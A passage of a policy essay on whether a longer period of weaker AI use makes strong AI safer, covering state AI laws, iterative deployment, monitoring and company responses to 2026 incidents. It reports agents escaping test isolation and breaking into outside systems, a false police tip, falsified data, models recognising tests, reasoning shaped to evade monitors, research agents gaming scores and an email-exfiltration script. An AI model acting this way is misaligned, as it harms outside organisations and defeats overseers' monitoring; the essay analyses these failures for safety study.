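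The real effects are probably much smaller than a year, since current state laws consist mostly of notices and reports. The direction of each effect still matters, because people often argue about preemption as if it helped or hurt AI as a whole. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have blocked both kinds of rule, and its effect on the early period is hard to predict.

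The June 2026 draft would have replaced state rules on developing AI but not those on using it. That alone would have shortened the early period. But the draft also required the largest developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records and staff, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A developer would have moved faster under the draft only if these audits were less of a burden than the state laws it replaced, including any that states would otherwise have passed later.

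Trahan's November version sets a federal minimum, so a developer would have to meet the stricter of the federal and state rules on each point. It therefore cannot loosen current rules on development. It would also leave state rules on use in place, so it would not spread weaker AI sooner.

### Whether differing state laws slow adoption

The technology industry argues that differing state laws hold back AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, worries that states will define AI products differently and that some services will leave states where complying is too hard. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle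 AI* (2025) adds that start-ups lack the lawyers that large companies have to handle these laws.

The number of laws is a poor measure of the burden on developers, because many cover narrow subjects such as deepfakes. Even laws on the same subject don't necessarily multiply the work. If one state requires incident reports within 15 days and another within 72 hours, a developer can satisfy both by sending every report within 72 hours. Conflicting laws are harder to comply with. Schruers's example, reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), is online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it.

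CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. Of that, $561 billion, or 94%, is extra tax revenue. This revenue depends on his assumption that firms would adopt AI faster and become more productive, so the economy would grow. Wagener therefore assumes that state laws substantially slow adoption, which is the claim the industry needs to prove.

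The assumption also implies a large effect. Federal taxes take roughly 17% of US output, so an extra $561 billion in revenue would require about $3.3 trillion in extra output, or around 1% of likely US output over the decade. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected all of AI's effects together to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over three years. It seems implausible that removing state AI laws alone would add most of that amount again, when the best-known of those laws had not yet taken effect.

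Limited survey evidence supports the industry's view. Firms told the OECD that legal uncertainty is one obstacle to using AI, and a business may hold back because of a law that has not yet taken effect. However, the share of American firms using AI kept rising while states were passing these laws, and it rose fastest after Colorado and Connecticut acted in May. The laws have therefore not stopped adoption, though it might have grown faster without them.

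Colorado's new law will allow a better test once it starts in January 2027. Economists can then compare how much firms in Colorado and similar firms in neighbouring states use AI to hire and lend, before and after that date. If use for drafting and summarising grows equally fast in Colorado and its neighbours but use for ranking applicants falls behind in Colorado, the law is probably the cause.

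### The case for state rules

Supporters of state rules argue first that Congress has not acted. Fiefia calls states "laboratories of democracy" because they can try different approaches and Congress can copy what works. This has already happened with frontier models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the June draft as turning the leading state laws on transparency, audits and whistleblower protection into national standards. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, California could not have enforced SB 53, and Congress would have had less to copy.

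A state can also make and correct a mistake without affecting the whole country. Colorado passed an ambitious law and, after objections, replaced it with a narrower one before firms had paid for anything beyond preparing to comply. A federal law with the same faults would have applied to every firm in the country, and Congress might have taken much longer to change it.

The speed of lawmaking matters more for AI than for most subjects. Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze on state laws because three years is "a lifetime in AI". A time horizon that doubles every four months grows about 500-fold in three years. Rules designed for 2026 models could miss the main danger in 2029. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze in the Great American AI Act. They warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court to get other state laws struck down.

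State rules on use may even help weaker AI to spread. Colorado requires developers to tell the firms that buy their systems about known limitations, the kinds of data used for training and when not to use the product. Hospitals that bought Epic's sepsis program would have benefited from this information. A buyer who knows where a system fails can rely on it more elsewhere, and customers may accept an automated decision more readily if they can ask a person to review it. Nobody has shown that these benefits outweigh the costs of compliance, but the industry's estimate includes only the costs.

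The case is weakest for frontier models. A catastrophe caused by one would affect more than one state, and a few states with large markets can in effect set rules for companies that serve the whole country. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, after which courts could settle direct conflicts as they usually do.

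### After the midterm elections

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They take over in January 2027. Many of them want stricter rules on AI companies, but they will be four votes short of the 60 needed to overcome a Senate filibuster. Trump can also veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so a new law needs either his signature or many Republican votes.

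Obernolte said in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. At the end of November, Trahan had still not published the full text of her revision, and she may advance it without him. Some Republicans may support the revision, since a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has members from both parties. The industry lost its best chance of a federal limit on state rules when control of the House changed.

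States could act sooner. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in Utah. Courts could still strike down individual laws, but unless Congress acts, companies in 2027 will face more state rules on both the use and development of AI.

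## What early use teaches about making stronger systems safe

A longer period of using weaker AI makes strong AI safer only if what people learn from it still holds for strong AI. There are technical reasons to expect that it will. Real use exposes failures that tests miss, researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and weaker AI can do some of the safety research. But a strong system may fail in ways that no weaker one could, and may be able to hide its failures.

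### Why research during takeoff may be worth more

The Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord made an early version of this case. People who work on AI safety long before strong AI exists don't know what form it will take, so their work may not help. In a slow takeoff they would have time to study the right kind of system, which could make their work several times more valuable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also expected concern to spread and bring in perhaps hundreds of times as much work. A slow takeoff also leaves more time for research that has to happen in sequence, however many people join in.

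Researchers had good reason to worry about starting safety work too early. Jan Leike, who led research at OpenAI on *alignment* (getting AI systems to act as people intend), recalls that strong AI once seemed likely to come from agents trained from scratch in games. Such agents would have known very little about what people value. Language models learn a lot about this from text, which removed some of the difficulties researchers had been preparing for.

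*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes Leike and goes further, arguing that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and governments have something definite to respond to. Starting takeoff sooner could therefore be worthwhile if it made takeoff last longer. The essay presents this argument to explain OpenAI's strategy and doesn't fully endorse it. Altman had written that many at the company thought an early but slow takeoff was the safest kind. One reason he gave was that a late takeoff could begin with a large stock of unused computing power, which would make it faster.

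A commenter on the essay guesses that a six-month pause in AI development would shorten takeoff by about three months, because chips would keep improving during the pause. The pause would be worthwhile only if a month during takeoff were worth less than two months before it. Another commenter thinks time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research, in which case the pause would lose five times as much as it gained.

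Both numbers are guesses, and a company that hurries now can't be sure of getting the time back. It can make takeoff start sooner by building faster, but how long takeoff lasts depends on the technology and on its rivals. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, hurrying may leave less time overall.

### Releasing models in stages

In 2019 OpenAI at first released only a smaller version of its language model GPT-2, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text. The Decoder reports that the company now calls this "outsized caution". *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's explanation, in which the company says it used to expect AGI to arrive in a single jump but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI therefore believes that the way to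 make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, which it calls *iterative deployment*. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disputes this history and argues that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment.

Real use can reveal failures that are too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in every 100,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of catching it, while customers who give the model a million tasks a day will run into it about ten times a day. Users also ask for things that no tester thought of.

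OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a failure and its repair. The company gave some of its staff access to a model that could work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got past it. OpenAI's existing tests had not shown this behaviour.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately. When it replayed some of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the missed cases to be minor. It then restored limited access. Since July, OpenAI has held that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so a developer should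 begin with limited, monitored use and be ready to pause or withdraw the model.

OpenAI learned all this though no hospital or bank was using the model. An AI company can learn from its own staff's use even if the rest of the economy adopts AI slowly. Wide use adds people and kinds of work, but many of the failures it reveals, such as errors in prescriptions, are probably weak evidence of how a system might act against its operators.

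Records of past use can also improve the tests for the next model. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, continue each task from the same point. Another model simulated the computer systems' responses. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

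### Failures of a different kind

Weaker AI often fails because it lacks some ability, while the failures people fear most from strong AI would result from its greater abilities. A lawyer who catches a chatbot inventing court cases learns to check its citations, but she learns nothing about whether a much more capable system would try to stop its operators from shutting it down. Developers could fix thousands of errors like invented citations and be no better prepared for failures like resisting shutdown.

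Some failures in 2026 were closer to the kind people fear. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them. Anthropic's checks before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe.

Looking back, Anthropic concluded that it had seen these kinds of failure before. It identified two problems, models interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue and models pursuing a task recklessly, and it had already published milder examples of both. Weaker models had therefore shown what kind of failure to expect, but not how bad it would get. Researchers can use this evidence to decide what to study, but a company can't determine from it whether its next model is safe to release.

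Anthropic then built a simulated version of one exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in it about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is much lower but still very high. The newer models took the harmful action only after stating that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how often they would do so in a real one.

### Removing the signs and leaving the cause

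Developers may also fix only the failures they can see. Suppose a model gives 100 misleading answers in a test and reviewers can recognise 80 of them. If training removes those 80, reviewers find none, but 20 remain. If training instead removes 40 of the 80 and makes the other 40 too subtle to notice, reviewers still find none, but 60 remain. Commercial pressure has a similar effect, since customers complain about the failures they notice.

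In reply to OpenAI's account of its long-running model, thezvi argued that iterative deployment can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but that patching each new symptom only postpones a disaster. OpenAI's results offer some evidence for both claims. In July, its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. When OpenAI later sampled runs on similar problems, 43% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol included speculation about other agents and how to contact them, compared with under 4% of those from Astra.

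But Britain's AI Security Institute tested Astra in a different situation, again a simulated cybersecurity exercise that seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. So Astra mostly stayed within the limit when the instructions stated it, but did not reliably do so when they left it out. If the repair had fixed the underlying cause, it would probably have worked better in this new situation.

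### Models that recognise a test

A model too weak to distinguish a test from real use will behave the same way in both, so its test results show how it will behave in real use. But models can become able to distinguish the two before they are strong AI, and they might then behave well only when they detect signs of a test.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined Astra over three days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate about 200 times lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's 36 of 100. Across Apollo's tests overall, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test 41.1% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. With Astra's reasoning turned up to the maximum, the rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence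 about Astra's alignment either way.

The replayed coding tasks came from real work and should have looked less like tests. Even so, Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of its runs, and Sol did in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The suspicion that the models wrote down therefore doesn't explain Astra's improvement, but unwritten suspicion could still explain some of it, and Astra tends to write down less of its reasoning than Sol.

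### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called a *chain of thought*, has become one of the main tools for catching misbehaviour, because a person or another model can read it for signs of bad intent. This monitoring works only if the text reveals what drives the model's behaviour.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but that its chain of thought is less useful for monitoring. Astra's reasoning is shorter and more often leaves out the evidence a monitor would need. Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning.

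OpenAI separately measured how well models can control how their reasoning looks. It gave them ordinary exam questions with an instruction about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. In passages of similar length, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it to mislead a monitor.

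None of this shows that Astra deceives monitors in ordinary use. Most of the worrying results come from experiments in which OpenAI told it to evade them, and the company found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did somewhat better on Astra than on Sol. But actions alone don't always reveal intent, such as whether a model did badly on a safety test on purpose.

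This is the clearest case so far of a safety method working less well on a stronger model, and the decline appeared within one model generation. OpenAI expects that if future models show similar declines, it will soon be much less confident that its present monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is looking into alternatives, including monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its text.

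Future designs could make the problem worse. Astra uses a "looped" design, which runs information through the same parts several times, so more of the work can happen without appearing as text. OpenAI is fairly confident that this did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were more worried that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

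### Letting AI do safety research

Monitoring might keep up if AI could improve safety methods as fast as it improves AI. Some of this work is already automated. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduces known failures, such as political bias, with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a larger experiment, done through a programme at Anthropic. It covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, revealing private information and agreeing with users who are wrong.

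For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. The agents could read each other's results and kept going for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to train on the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

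The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of its gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the shares closed on three to five such tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* shares together and takes the *n*th root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third therefore scores zero, so the agents could not succeed by doing well on only some of the tests.

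Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also helped on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further trials still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for just one test, the improvement did not carry over.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas and gave them up to eight hours each. On each of the seven failures the researchers tackled, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so trying many methods is cheap.

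The improvements came with worse instruction following. Scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The experiment was supposed to reject methods that damaged a model's abilities, but its check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points.

A further trial was closer to the situation that matters, where a weaker model has to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received little of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 brought the early version to 65% on an automated alignment audit. The released model, which had received Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

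Sonnet 5 was barely weaker than Opus 4.8, the model it was aligning. They score 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's capability index, and the best models currently gain two points in about seven weeks. The result is encouraging for plans to have each generation of AI align the next in small steps, but it is much weaker evidence that a model could align a far more capable one.

That hope also depends on safety research being easier to check than to do. Checking is easier when a good test exists, as it does for the ten failures in this experiment, but nobody can write a test for a failure they haven't thought of. Chen and colleagues add that some serious failures may appear only after days of work, so fixes for them would take much longer to test. Safety research could then fall behind even if AI did most of it.

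The AI agents doing the research may also be untrustworthy. A monitor caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by retraining the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, so it could miss more cheating by a successor whose reasoning is harder to read.

### How many rounds of repair fit into an early period

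Suppose a company releases a new frontier model every four months, and strong AI can do tasks 1,000 times as long as the first of these models can. (The 1,000 is invented. At METR's four-month doubling time, an increase that large would take a little over three years.) If the company finds each model's main failures within two months and fixes them in another two, each round of finding and fixing takes four months, and every new model includes the fixes for the previous model's failures.

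Finding failures can take much longer. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company did not discover it until August because its first search missed the relevant records. If a failure takes seven months to find and two to repair, the repair is ready in month nine and goes into the model released in month twelve. The table shows how many rounds can happen in a row in each case, and how much the length of tasks AI can do grows during each round.

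| Early period | Four-month rounds | Growth per round | Twelve-month rounds | Growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 10 times | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 3 years | 9 | 2.2 times | 3 | 10 times |
| 10 years | 30 | 1.3 times | 10 | 2 times |

A longer early period gives developers more rounds and makes each step smaller, so a repair has a better chance of still working on the next model. Finding failures faster helps in the same way. A company that takes four months per round gets almost as many rounds in three years as a company that takes twelve months per round gets in ten. In the worst case in the table, the company can make only one repair, and it doesn't learn whether that repair works until it switches on strong AI.

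The count gives every round equal weight, but the last few probably matter most, because those systems are the most like strong AI. We might learn less about deception from thirty rounds with models that can't deceive anyone than from one round with a model that can. The count also doesn't show whether a round with no observed failures means that the last fix worked or that the model has learned to avoid detection. If several companies released models at once, there would be more failures to learn from, but only if the companies told each other about them.

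The count also assumes that people can recover from every failure in time to fix it. They have so far, but a system capable of causing a catastrophe might cause one the first time it fails.

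## How early accidents, profits and dependence affect later safety

Society has recovered from every AI failure so far, and each failure gives people a chance to demand better safeguards before a worse one happens. But wide use of weaker AI earns AI companies the money to build stronger systems sooner, and it can leave hospitals, banks and ministries unable to work without AI.

### Whether accidents bring safeguards

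Christiano expects strong AI to appear in a world where strange things are already happening and most people are alarmed. An accident or near miss with weaker AI could then be a *warning event*, which shows people a danger that stronger AI could pose. Even a legislator who has never read about AI safety can understand a break-in, for example. The most useful warning event would frighten people into acting without causing irreparable harm.

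In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that people who hope for a warning event imagine everyone else reacting as they would themselves. Politicians, he wrote, "have their own ways of reacting". He gave the example of Covid, when the world was alarmed but the FDA kept to its leisurely pace, and nobody hurried to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of their doses.

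Yudkowsky also doubts that a smaller accident brings a proportionally smaller response. He argues that if somebody had flown a small plane into a building and killed 100 people a year before September 11, 2001, the world would not have taken a tenth of the measures it took after the September 11 attacks. The operators of an AI system may also misread the warning and be pleased with a system that looks well behaved because it has learned to avoid whatever they would notice. If one company did get scared and stop, he expects another would carry on.

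Covid is a mixed example. Governments reacted very strongly, but often not in the ways specialists wanted. They closed schools and borders within weeks and had vaccines within a year. The events of 2026 allow a more direct test.

### The July intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents through cybersecurity tests that its staff had tried to isolate from the internet. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that the agents got past this isolation and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. They ran code on dozens of its servers and exposed a limited amount of private data. The intrusion lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, three days before OpenAI noticed anything unusual in its systems. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents were responsible.

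Other companies then reported similar failures. Nigerian Tribune's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* describes one from May, when a Google Gemini model reached the internet from a badly configured test and entered three companies' systems. It also lists a case in which an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Meta also reported a breach, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

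### What the companies did

The July intrusion had its clearest effect on OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then restored this work piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes.

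OpenAI said it slowed down because of the intrusion and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the company's "critical" level for cyberattacks. In September it described the same pause only as a response to the intrusion. The intrusion therefore caused at least part of the slowdown, but OpenAI might have slowed down because of Astra anyway.

The pause was also narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued smaller training runs and work on customer products. Astra began to reach the public sixteen days after OpenAI announced the pause.

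A change in monitoring may matter more, because it is permanent. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools. When the monitoring system raises its most serious alarm, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

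These measures did not prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that this second pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed.

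The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found further weaknesses in an earlier pilot review. One weakness could have let agents avoid monitoring of hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told both groups it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but neither had checked the fixes.

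The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, about a fifth of the time it takes for the length of tasks AI can do to double. They gave OpenAI time to repair its systems but gave hospitals and regulators little extra time to prepare.

### What governments and voters did

The political response began quickly. At the end of July, dozens of public interest groups and academics asked Congress to investigate the intrusion, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, cited the intrusion when they introduced a bill requiring developers to build "kill switches" for their models. Trahan cited Anthropic's disclosures when she called for votes on the FRONTIER Act. But she and Obernolte had published the draft of that bill in June, so the July intrusion could have added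 support for it but could not have prompted it.

On September 9, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry and called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after it detected misbehaviour. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also sent questions. OpenAI then called for mandatory national rules, including independent assessments and incident reports, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

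The same week, two researchers drew wide attention by warning that Anthropic and OpenAI were developing AI recklessly and that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued that a more capable group of agents behaving like those in July could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The July intrusion clearly shaped his argument, though he was also worried about AI's growing role in AI research.

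President Trump, by contrast, said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to reports by CBS and the Associated Press from the end of September. The accord he signed with six technology companies on September 29 is voluntary.

The next day a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents, which OpenAI's Sam Altman declined to attend. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators disagreed over whether slowing AI would give China the lead. The House was still revising the FRONTIER Act in early December.

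Amodei had expected this delay. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written in June, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in the November 3 elections, and that most voters thought AI did more harm than good. The published results do not connect these views to the July intrusion. CBS's earlier polling traced the opposition to data centres to worries about the environment and local resources. Other issues mattered to more voters, with about nine in ten calling government corruption a major factor and about as many saying the same of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026).

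This fits Yudkowsky's prediction fairly well. The public became alarmed about AI, but it most clearly opposed nearby data centres rather than unmonitored training runs. Such opposition could still slow strong AI if it left companies short of computing power, though it would slow weaker AI too.

Some of the alarm was about accidents that AI did not seem to have caused. After computers failed in November at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and two other organisations, the homeland security secretary repeated a contact's guess that superintelligence was responsible. Investigators found ordinary causes, such as a router installation at the FAA.

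Lau and colleagues report that the new House caucus on AI safety plans to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems fail, working out the causes and advising Congress. If it works, at least some legislators will be prepared for the next accident.

### A comparison with Three Mile Island

The nuclear power industry missed one early warning and used another. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and its operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, so nobody was hurt. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned that operators elsewhere could do the same, but the company did not send them new instructions. In March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

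After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny reported within seven months, and regulators demanded better training and control rooms. That December, electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants and share reports of failures, including minor ones. Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that this worked because each company knew that an accident at any plant could ruin them all.

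Orders for new American reactors had already declined before the accident at Three Mile Island, with utilities ordering only a handful a year since 1975. The accident reinforced that decline, though it is often blamed for ending the construction of new reactors.

The July intrusion did little lasting damage, which makes it more like Davis-Besse than Three Mile Island. The AI industry has done better at spreading the news than the nuclear industry did. OpenAI published its investigation in August, and on November 18 it disclosed a near miss in which an agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

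Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* (2026) reports that more than 100 organisations joined an alliance Nvidia started to write security standards for AI agents. The alliance has a similar purpose to the nuclear institute, but so far it has less power.

Reactor owners also had much longer than AI companies do to apply what they learned. An American utility could train its staff on the lessons of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and run the same reactor for another thirty years. An AI company that needs a year to apply a lesson will be training a very different model by then.

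### How sales pay for the next model

Revenue from weaker AI speeds up the development of strong AI. When a bank pays for an AI system, the developer can show investors growing sales and raise money by borrowing or selling shares. It uses the money to rent more computing power, and cloud companies build data centres to supply it. The developer can then train a more capable model, which attracts customers who had no use for the last one.

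The largest technology companies plan to spend about $750 billion on AI in 2026, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). The table combines company plans with figures from Portfolio's *A Big Tech nem lassít az AI-adatközpontokkal* (2026), LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) and Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

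| Company | Capital spending, 2026 | Outlook for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | Substantially more |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | A significant further increase |
| Microsoft | about $175 billion | |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | Banks expect an increase |
| SpaceX | $88 billion | $278 billion |

Forecasts in July suggested that capital spending by the first four companies could pass $1 trillion in 2027, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026). Bank of America later estimated up to $1.163 trillion for the largest cloud companies. These figures are between a third and 55% higher than $750 billion. If training's share of spending stayed constant, the increase alone would raise effective compute by between an eighth and a fifth of an order of magnitude. That is a small part of the four orders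 of magnitude in Davidson's best guess for the whole takeoff, but better chips and algorithms add to it.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue reached $17 billion, slightly less than the $17.5 billion it spent on computing. The company also expects nearly $900 billion in future computing and infrastructure costs, or about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. It can pay these costs only if sales keep growing quickly, so a long pause would be very expensive. If half of its current computing went to research, leaving that half idle for two weeks would waste about $1.3 billion.

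Companies also invest in AI to protect their existing business. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 17% in the second quarter to 12% in the third, as users read AI summaries instead of clicking on links. AI is making Google's main business less profitable, but the company is under pressure to keep spending on AI because it could otherwise lose those users to a rival's chatbot.

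The money for AI development could still run out. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had $36 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025, but were $45 billion short a year later. On October 29, 2026, these three and Microsoft lost about $900 billion in market value as investors questioned the returns on this spending. If investors forced a cut in spending, strong AI would probably arrive later, and the period of weaker AI before it would be longer.

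### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

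The new condition shows how competition weakened the commitment. The pledge is weakest in a close race, when companies are most tempted to skip safety work. Suppose two companies are equally advanced and both find that their next model is unsafe. A pledge like Anthropic's new one would not make either of them pause, because neither has a significant lead. It would work if one company were a year ahead, but that company would have time to spare anyway.

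Anthropic can reasonably argue in its defence that the world may be worse off if a careful company stops alone and a careless one takes the lead. It can also argue that a promise its directors would break under pressure protects nobody and could mislead governments into thinking they need not act. Quartz reports that in January Amodei described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap". His September proposal to coordinate the pace of progress is an attempt to escape it, because a company loses much less by slowing down if its rivals do too.

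OpenAI's two pauses show that a company can sometimes stop unilaterally despite competition. But both pauses were short, and OpenAI could keep selling its existing models. A company that had to stop for a year would give up much more.

### What companies do with the money

Profits can also make AI safer by paying for precautions. OpenAI could not raise the computing cost of so much of its research by a fifth without money from customers or investors. If strong AI arrives anyway, it may be better for rich companies with large security teams to develop it than for small ones that can barely afford to train a model.

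Extra safety funding from AI sales does not fully make up for having less time before strong AI arrives. Suppose that without large sales, strong AI would arrive in five years and companies would spend $1 billion a year on safety research. With large sales, it would arrive in three years and they would spend $2 billion a year. Total spending would rise from $5 billion to $6 billion, which would help with work that many teams can do at once. But researchers would have two fewer years for work in which each experiment depends on the last. Companies also don't have to spend the extra revenue on safety, which got only a small share of Anthropic's research computing in July.

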